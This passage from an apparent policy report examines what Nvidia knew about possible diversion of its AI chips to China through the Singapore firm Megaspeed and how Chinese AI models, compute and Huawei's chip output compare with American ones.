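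Nvidia may already have some of this information. Tom's Hardware reported that in July 2026, at the White House's urging, Nvidia sent staff to verify customers' data centres. If Nvidia published how many chips its staff expected to find and how many they found, outsiders could estimate the losses among those customers, but not among companies it had already stopped supplying.

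## What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed when it denied diversion

Nvidia says it has compared shipments with the chips on site for at least one customer, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, and found no evidence of diversion. But when Huang denied in November 2025 that AI chips were being diverted, he had known since 2024 that the American government was investigating Megaspeed for possible diversion. Nvidia's top lawyer has since testified that the company blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, after Nvidia's inspectors could not open some crates, and that he told Huang at once.

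Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it sent chips to China. Even if it sent none, Huang could still have been wrong to say there was no evidence of diversion.

### Megaspeed's imports and the chips on site

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said its rise began in 2023, when Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang) took control. Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026) includes his exchange with Jensen Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026.

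Van Hollen noted that Megaspeed began growing rapidly shortly after the October 2023 export rule. He described the rule as covering companies that the Chinese government owned or controlled, but it also covers private Chinese companies. If Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent, selling it restricted chips without a licence would have violated the rule even if every chip stayed in Malaysia and none were diverted.

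In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that, according to customs records, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs. Only a few thousand Blackwell chips were visible in its data centres. Nvidia said that others were in warehouses.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the customs figure covers all of Nvidia's GPUs and the data-centre figure covers only Blackwell. Some of the chips could also have been in warehouses. New data centres often wait months for power and cooling, and a buyer who expected a shortage or tighter rules had reason to order early. But AI chips lose value as better ones come out, so a company would not want to keep billions of dollars' worth in storage for long. Chips in sealed crates are also the hardest to verify, because the crates could be empty or contain replicas.

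By a rough middle estimate, 420,000 restricted chips had reached China by late 2026. Megaspeed's known imports equal about a third of that number. If most of those imports went on to China, Megaspeed was one of the main channels, but nobody has published a count of how many chips left its sites.

### What Nvidia said and what it knew

Most of the evidence about what Nvidia knew comes from testimony in December 2026. Huang told senators that he first learned of the American investigation in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, answered questions from House investigators on 2 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives the main points, and Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told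 Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) quotes him at more length. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) had given their own chronology in a joint statement on 16 November.

| Date | What Nvidia said in public | What Nvidia knew, by later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | Huang learned of an American investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Late in the year, Nvidia knew that Commerce was checking on chips already shipped to Megaspeed. |
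| May 2025 | On 17 May Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. | During the month, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. |
| Spring or summer 2025 | – | Huang met a Megaspeed lawyer about a Singapore government investigation into Alice Huang. |
| June 2025 | – | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, according to Commerce and Justice. |
| October 2025 | – | Nvidia's team could not complete a check at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. Teter says he then ordered the block and told Huang. |
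| 20 November 2025 | Huang repeated the denial. | All of the above, although Huang says he learned of the block "quite a bit later". |
| October 2026 | Huang said Nvidia had counted every one of Megaspeed's GPUs. | Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU, according to Teter. |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang said chips were being smuggled, but that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. | Nvidia was still learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from press reports. |

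The May 2025 denial is the easier one to defend. Huang knew the government suspected Megaspeed, but investigators often look into companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. The departments give only the month of Commerce's request for records, so it may have arrived after he spoke.

By November, Huang had much less excuse for denying diversion. The New York Times had published an article about Megaspeed on 9 October under the headline "A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales". This helps Huang a little, because the suspicion was already public. But readers of the article could not have known that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed, so anyone who heard Huang's denial would naturally assume that Nvidia had looked at the reports and was satisfied.

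### June or October

The Commerce and Justice Departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on the no-sell list in June 2025. Teter says Nvidia never told the government that. When House investigators asked whether either department had checked the date with Nvidia before publishing it, he answered, "Not to my knowledge", and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting".

According to Teter, the block came in October, after Megaspeed denied Nvidia access to its facilities in Malaysia. Megaspeed had told Nvidia's team that they could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. "I'm only sure that we did it in October," Teter said. Evans (2026) writes in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Teter could not recall a block in June.

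Huang's answer to a senator is weak evidence that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. When Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked about the decision to stop selling in June 2025, Huang said inspections had given Nvidia the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But two days earlier Huang had told House investigators that he could not confirm when or why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so he may simply have accepted the date in Rounds's question.

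Both dates could be right if Nvidia restricted some sales in June and extended the block in October. That is a guess, but Nvidia's records should show whether it is correct, because compliance lists normally include the date of each entry.

The June date is better for Nvidia's compliance record, because it would mean the company stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for records. If the block came in October, Nvidia left Megaspeed unblocked for about four months after American agents had inspected it and questioned its chief executive. Huang's denial looks bad on either date. He made it five months after a June block or about a month after an October one, when the reason for the block should have been fresh in his mind.

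Huang and Teter gave investigators different accounts of when Huang learned of the block. Huang said that he learned of it much later, that he didn't recall knowing the reason, and that Megaspeed was a small customer by then. Teter testified the next day, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026).

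Teter has an interest in showing that he kept his boss informed, and Huang has an interest in denying that he knew. Teter's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and is awkward for the company he still works for. If Huang's account is right, he said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion without asking his own lawyers whether they had seen any.

A no-sell listing may also not have stopped server makers from supplying Megaspeed. Teter said that Nvidia does not automatically tell server makers when it adds a name to the list, so one could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing about the block. He also confirmed that Nvidia can see who the server makers' customers are, so Nvidia could have noticed such sales. There is no public evidence that any took place.

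### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Van Hollen reminded Huang that in October 2026 he had claimed to have studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and counted every GPU. Huang described the checks more modestly to the senators, saying that during site visits Nvidia had compared the inventory in the data centres with its shipments, and "we have found no evidence that the claims were substantiated".

Teter said that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every GPU and could not rule out diversion on a small scale or at a later date. He did not know whether even 50 missing Blackwell chips would have raised concern. At about $65,000 each in a server, 50 chips are worth more than $3 million, not much less than the total involved in the Florida smuggling case.

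Nvidia could have learned a good deal by checking a sample of chips. If 1 per cent of Megaspeed's chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. But this works only if the inspectors choose which chips to check. They cannot verify the contents of crates that the customer keeps closed. Megaspeed's explanation for keeping some crates closed may have been true. Malaysian authorities said in November 2026 that they were investigating Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, over the possible diversion of advanced AI chips.

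When Van Hollen asked whether Nvidia had checked all of Megaspeed's affiliates, Huang said that the company did not yet know who they all were or whether the reported relationships were real. A count at Megaspeed's own sites could be accurate and still miss chips that an affiliate had bought. So in October 2026, Nvidia could honestly have said only that it had found no shortfall at the sites it had been able to inspect.

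### The senators' letters

The two Senate letters of 2026 were about Nvidia's denials. On 23 March, days after the Supermicro charges, Senators Warren and Banks asked the Commerce Department in the first letter whether those denials had misled officials into granting licences for China, Reuters reported.

Huang can hardly have misled Commerce, at least about Megaspeed. The department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records, so by the time it approved the H200 it knew about as much as he did. That weakens the senators' theory, but it means Commerce has to explain why it trusted the industry's checks.

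Warren wrote again on 1 June, this time to Teter and to Brooke Seawell, who chairs the audit committee of Nvidia's board. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, she asked for answers by 18 June to four questions:

- whether the audit committee agreed that unlawful diversion of billions of dollars' worth of products was a material risk to Nvidia;
- whether it had reviewed the company's export compliance and customer checks since the Supermicro indictment;
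- whether it had commissioned any independent evaluation, for example by outside auditors;
- what records or data company officers had given it to support their claims of "no evidence".

The fourth question is the most useful because it concerns the basis for the denials. If Nvidia had a file of completed inspections, Huang's statement at least summarized real work. If the file also included the Malaysian visit, the directors could have asked why he left it out.

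Huang declined a separate invitation to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June. He offered to host lawmakers at Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Warren replied in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026) that the public deserved answers in a public forum. Six months later, she got him to appear in one.

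### Commerce, Justice and the trade blacklist

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, an in-person visit to see whether the goods were where they should be, at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation at its own request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

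Commerce could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It had not done so by 10 November 2026, more than 16 months after the check. AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for this and said several other departments had supported listing Megaspeed "for months". Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the department's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Warren told the Senate hearing that Commerce had "reportedly muzzled investigators", but she did not offer evidence there.

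Megaspeed had known that it was a target since agents turned up in June 2025. Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay blacklisting a suspect, because a listing warns the company and may make evidence harder to collect, but Megaspeed had already been warned. After the agents' visit, waiting mainly kept legal the sales that other departments wanted to stop.

Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 13 months earlier by Teter's account and 17 months earlier by the government's. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, asked Teter why Nvidia had cut off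 a company that was not on any government list. The question was hostile, but the answer partly favours Nvidia because the company acted on its suspicions well before the government did.

Nvidia's contacts with the government during this period are harder to defend. After Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, Teter spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to find out more about the case. He then told Megaspeed's lawyer about his conversations with BIS. A supplier has good reason to ask BIS whether a customer is safe to sell to, but much less reason to report back to a customer under investigation.

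Investigators asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. He said one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). He was voicing a suspicion, and he also felt that Huang had withheld information from him. Teter's messages to Megaspeed's lawyer would be better evidence.

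### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang had been passing information to Beijing, and that Megaspeed was suspected of steering Nvidia chips to China. China's foreign ministry called the intelligence allegation "entirely baseless", and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Huang testified that he had an affair with her from late 2024 until about the start of 2026, a period that overlapped with the American investigation and included both possible dates for the block.

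AFP gives the sequence that followed:

- 8 November: Nvidia's board announced its own investigation of Huang. The shares soon fell by as much as 8 per cent, a loss of about $300 billion in market value.
- 12 November: Huang resigned, and Kress took over as interim chief executive. Megaspeed said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls and would work with the American government.
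- 13 November: Lawmakers summoned Huang to testify in early December.
- 15 November: Megaspeed said that Alice Huang had left more than a year earlier and had no current role there.
- 16 November: The administration announced the new controls on remote access, and Commerce and Justice published their joint statement.
- 23 November: Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang, with what it called "input" from senior government officials. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed the same day.

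The government played an unusual part in the last step. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The same administration was leading a criminal investigation in which Nvidia was a witness. During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise" (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). This doesn't show that anyone interfered with prosecutors, but if the administration closes the case without charges, it will find it harder to convince Nvidia's critics that the decision was fair.

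### Belief, evidence and proof

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling chips. Huang answered that, "regretfully", he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He said the leaks occurred further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

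Warren said Huang had lied when he denied there was any evidence of smuggling. "It was not a lie," Huang replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He also insisted that he had "made statements that were truthful", as quoted in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (Bell, 2026).

Nothing made public so far shows that Huang privately thought Megaspeed was diverting chips. If he sincerely believed his original statement, that is a good defence against a charge of lying, but it does not make the statement true. Huang and his critics have argued over at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

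The claim "There is no evidence of diversion" is false if there is any real sign of diversion, even a weak one. The unopened crates were such a sign, because a company that has moved its chips elsewhere is more likely to keep inspectors away from the boxes than a company that still has them. The crates could have had an innocent explanation, and Huang could still have believed Megaspeed, but he would then have been rejecting evidence he found unconvincing, not lacking evidence.

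It would have been much safer for Huang to say that there was no proof. In November 2025 nobody had proved that Megaspeed diverted anything, and the first guilty plea in an AI-chip smuggling case became public only in December. If Huang had said that he was aware of suspicions about some customers and that none had been proved, he would have been accurate and would have given investors and officials information they wanted.

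By December 2026, Huang had more or less retreated to a claim about Nvidia's own conduct, that it did not knowingly sell to smugglers. He said in a written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. This could be true no matter how many chips reached China. It could even be true of a company that never checked its customers, because such a company would form few beliefs about them.

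The word "customer" narrows the claim further. Nvidia's direct customers are mostly server makers. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the people who rent computing power from data centres, Huang said that "obviously they're not my customers". If he used the word the same way in his written statement, the statement may not cover chips Nvidia sold to a server maker for a suspect data centre. Teter accepted a broader duty, agreeing that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows the servers will go to a cloud company that is diverting chips.

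The narrower claims also don't justify the May 2025 statement, which was about "any AI chip diversion" and did not mention Megaspeed. Even if Megaspeed never diverted a chip, the smuggling that others have admitted was already going on by then.

Warren overstated her case too. In her opening statement, as transcribed by Decoding Fox News, she said that Huang's lies "were not accidental" and were part of a deliberate strategy of selling to front companies for China. To prove that he lied, she would have to show what he believed at the time. An email in which he or Teter discussed the crates before 20 November 2025 would help considerably. The public record so far is consistent with a deliberate lie, but also with a chief executive who preferred not to look closely at bad news about a customer.

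### Red flags with a customer's name on them

Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, told Huang she could not tell whether she was hearing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The difference matters under the export rules because willful avoidance of the facts can count as knowledge, while ordinary carelessness generally does not.

Nvidia can't answer here that the warnings were too general to act on, because they were about one named company and reached Nvidia directly.

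Teter said that neither Megaspeed's ownership structure nor its lack of revenue had raised a red flag when Nvidia took it on as a customer. BIS lists a customer with little business background as a red flag, so Nvidia should at least have asked who was paying for the chips. There may have been a good answer, because many companies that rent out AI chips were new in 2023, and investors or lenders often paid for their first servers.

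The post-shipment checks of late 2024 are ambiguous, because BIS checks many buyers without accusing them of anything. But by June 2025, Commerce had asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed, Huang had known of the investigation for at least five months, and Singapore was looking into Megaspeed's chief executive. At that point the guidance required Nvidia to find out where the chips were before selling any more, and to hold off on the sale or go to BIS if it was not satisfied with the answers.

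Nvidia visited the sites, talked to BIS and eventually stopped selling to Megaspeed. If the block began in June, Nvidia came close to following the guidance. If it began in October, the most important sales are those between May and October 2025, including any through server makers. The order books for those months would show whether Nvidia kept shipping while its questions were unanswered. If it did not, the case that Nvidia broke the law over Megaspeed in 2025 would be weak.

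Even with continued sales, a regulator would have to show that Nvidia was aware of a "high probability" of diversion, and an open investigation does not necessarily prove that. Nvidia could argue that Commerce knew more than Nvidia did and had still left Megaspeed off the Entity List. That argument is strong on the risk that chips would later be diverted, but weaker on whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, because the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies applied whether or not the buyer was on a list.

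A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The department had subpoenaed the company as a witness, according to *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). The official's statement carries considerable weight because prosecutors had been investigating for over a year and can obtain documents that senators have not seen. But BIS can impose civil penalties on a lower standard of proof than prosecutors must meet, and it has not said whether it is considering any.

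Five days after the official spoke, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. If they prove that servers meant for Megaspeed went to China, Huang's belief about the company was mistaken, but he may still have had grounds for it in 2025.

### Who was responsible, and the new board committee

Huang and Teter, the two men who should have known most about Megaspeed, each described the final decision on compliance as someone else's. According to Mast, Huang told the House investigators that Teter was where "the buck stops" on export compliance. Teter disagreed, calling compliance a "team and companywide effort", though he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he ran. He also declined to accept responsibility for the damage to Nvidia's credibility.

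Nvidia has since changed that system. Huang told the Senate that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that the board had set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang.

A separate compliance chief should make it harder for everyone to shift blame to someone else. The board committee could do more, because part of the problem in 2025 was that Nvidia's lawyers knew a fact that did not change what its chief executive said in public. Directors could have stopped Huang from repeating in November that there was no diversion if they had been told of every addition to the no-sell list and the reasons for it. In his statement, Huang did not say who would sit on the committee or whether compliance staff could report to it without going through him.

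## Whether China is nearly level and what chip sales change

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were about half a year behind the best American ones. Huawei's best AI chip was about four years behind Nvidia's, and Huawei was on course to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Whether China looks nearly level or far behind therefore depends on whether one compares models or chips. The effect of chip sales on these gaps is harder to establish. Nvidia argues that withholding American chips speeds up Huawei, while Anthropic argues that selling them relieves a shortage China can't relieve on its own.

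### The best models

Researchers measure the lag in months by finding how much earlier an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

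DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8, so V3.2 was at least seven months behind. The scores have a margin of error of about three points, and the best American score was rising by a point or more a month, so any single estimate of the lag could easily be off by two or three months.

Some observers thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 had closed the gap between Chinese and American AI in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes American officials and executives who had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

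K3's results varied widely by task. It was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking in which people vote on which model builds the better web page, scoring 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). British and American government testers found it "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking tasks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

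The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six months. He also noted that its unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that is right, K3 was about as good as people should have expected from a Chinese model by then, and they were surprised because they judged it on its best results.

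Other estimates are close to his. The British institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A forum discussion of American government tests was titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant objected that American officials were reporting that American models did best on tests only those officials could run. That is a fair complaint, although keeping tests private prevents developers from training their models on the questions.

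### Total compute

China is much further behind in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied China with 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). A large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

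The Chinese total is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much computing China's chatbots, recommendation systems and other services need. After allowing for idle time, it arrives at a minimum of 431,000 H100-equivalents, plus about 128,000 for training. Together these are less than a third of two million, though the United States is far ahead on either figure. Chinese companies may use many of their chips badly, or the demand estimate may miss a lot of research.

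Rented chips could make a bigger difference. Epoch AI counts only chips physically in China, and nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent elsewhere. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about nine million H100-equivalents were available to rent commercially. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of them, that would add almost half to the computing power they had in China.

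Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to the leading ones because a follower needs much less compute than a leader. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released that July. Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two and a half points of Grok 4's score, and if the Grok estimate, which is speculative, is roughly right, it did so with less than 1 per cent of the compute. A follower can use published methods and train on the answers of the leader's models, but it still needs chips to serve customers, run experiments and build models better than any that exist.

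### Huawei's chips and how many it can make

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Huawei's position. Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. Nvidia's B300 does almost seven times as much arithmetic as the 950DT. Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024, until late 2028.

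Huawei makes up for some of this by joining more chips together. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Data travelling between distant chips in such a system passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the work.

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year. They would also equal about 390,000 Blackwells. This is well above 4 per cent of six million Blackwells, or 240,000, because Nvidia's average chip in 2026 was more powerful than a Blackwell. At a rough middle estimate, all the restricted chips smuggled into China by late 2026 equal slightly less than one year of Huawei's output, whereas the lower figure would make them equal to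 more than a year.

Part of Huawei's difficulty is yield, the share of chips that leave the factory in working order. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If 70 per cent of a factory's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only about 12 per cent of its 800-square-millimetre chips will. Huawei cut the main pieces of silicon in its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres to 400, which by the same arithmetic would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, but a higher yield would explain why Huawei chose a smaller design.

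Memory is the tighter limit. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million Ascend chips by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in volume.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
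- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

Only about one chip in six therefore has Chinese HBM, and the stockpile should run out in 2026. Even the 240,000 may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that nobody had named Huawei's supplier. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

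Processor factories are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that a large expansion of Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could produce at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes a much faster expansion, to four million Huawei chips in 2027, and still puts Huawei's computing power at 2 per cent of Nvidia's that year.

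### Researchers, energy and Huang's remarks

China does best on the two measures with the weakest data. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) credits China with a "deep bench" of AI engineers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that China trailed the US by six to 18 months because it lacked compute, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). These are judgements by informed people and would be hard to convert into a lag in months.

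The anonymous compilation *US vs China* concludes that a shortage of power limits growth in compute more in America than in China. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that Huang has made a similar point about construction, saying that China can "build a hospital in a weekend" while an American data centre takes three years.

China's plentiful electricity lets it run less efficient chips, but it still has to make them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Huawei's Horinger site needs 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for a server with Blackwell chips.

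| Measure | China's position in 2026 | Huang's remarks | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | About four to eight months behind | "Right behind us"; about six months behind | Good |
| Total compute | About a seventh of the American total | China has "all the chips they need" | Poor |
| Chip quality | About four years behind | "Nanoseconds behind" | Poor |
| Chip output | Under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, in computing power | Huawei is "flourishing" | Fair: fast growth from a small base |
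| Researchers | Strong, but hard to measure | About half the world's AI researchers | Plausible |
| Energy | Ahead | China is well ahead | Good |

Huang's slogans go wrong mainly where he applies the small gap in models to chips.

### Whether the controls speed up Huawei

Huawei has grown quickly under the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that its output rose 59 per cent, from 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects an increase of nearly 90 per cent in 2026. On these figures, growth accelerated after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, as one would expect if Nvidia's argument is right.

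The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Huawei built many of its 2025 chips from parts it already had, including about $500 million of processor wafers bought from Taiwan's TSMC through another company in 2024, so it must have planned much of the expansion before the H20 ban. Huawei was also growing in 2024, when Nvidia's sales to China reached a record, and it kept growing in 2026 after Washington loosened the rules. Without comparable figures for 2021 to 2023, we can't tell whether the restrictions of October 2022 and October 2023 changed how fast it grew.

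Huang also tends to treat export controls as one policy, although different controls affect Huawei differently. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while banning sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Even if Huang is right about lost customers, there could still be good reason to keep the controls on memory and machinery. Epoch AI concludes that the controls overall have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

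Nvidia has a better case when it says that Huawei learns from developers who have to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek has made training on domestic chips a priority and expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train them. Few companies would go to this trouble if they could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

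Beijing called for more domestic chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, seven years before the first AI-chip controls. In June 2026, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Chinese chipmakers should gain a significantly larger share of the domestic market as Beijing pressed for self-reliance. Washington was licensing H200 sales to China at the time. The think tank IFP expects Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules whatever the United States does.

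American policy probably did strengthen Beijing's resolve. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate over the H200, describes a fear that buying the chip would tie China's AI to a supply Washington can cut at will. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, complained that America eases its controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses" (Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026)). The newspaper is state-run and Huo was giving more or less the official line, but the history supports him. This supports Nvidia's account of the past more than its proposal, because if Chinese officials expect any licence to be temporary, a new round of licences won't persuade them to stop backing Huawei.

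### What Chinese companies did when they could buy

Chinese companies have generally bought Nvidia's chips when both governments allowed it, as with the H20 in early 2025 and the H200 in the quarter to October 2026. The low sales in between are poor evidence that the companies had lost interest, because Beijing was discouraging purchases. According to IFP, Huang said in March 2026 that Nvidia would restart H200 production because it had obtained Chinese approvals.

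Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this preference to the unstable and poorly documented software for Chinese chips. Price is another reason. By September 2026, Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, an increase of 20 to 50 per cent in two months (China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters). A smuggled server with eight B300s cost about $1 million, or $125,000 per chip, but its buyer still got about twice as much arithmetic per dollar as a buyer of the 950DT, and the price included the rest of the server.

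Nvidia probably took few sales from Huawei, which raised its prices sharply in the same quarter that Nvidia made its largest licensed deliveries. A company with unsold chips does not usually do that. The reported cause was the cost of HBM, so the increase doesn't prove that Huawei was turning customers away. But the memory shortage that raised its costs also limited how many chips it could make.

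### Whether licensed sales relieve a shortage

The most direct evidence of a shortage comes from Liang. He reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's compute could support only models with tens of billions of parameters, and that training larger ones would take far more compute than it could get (TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026)). DeepSeek's published models have hundreds of billions, so he presumably meant the parameters a model uses at any one time.

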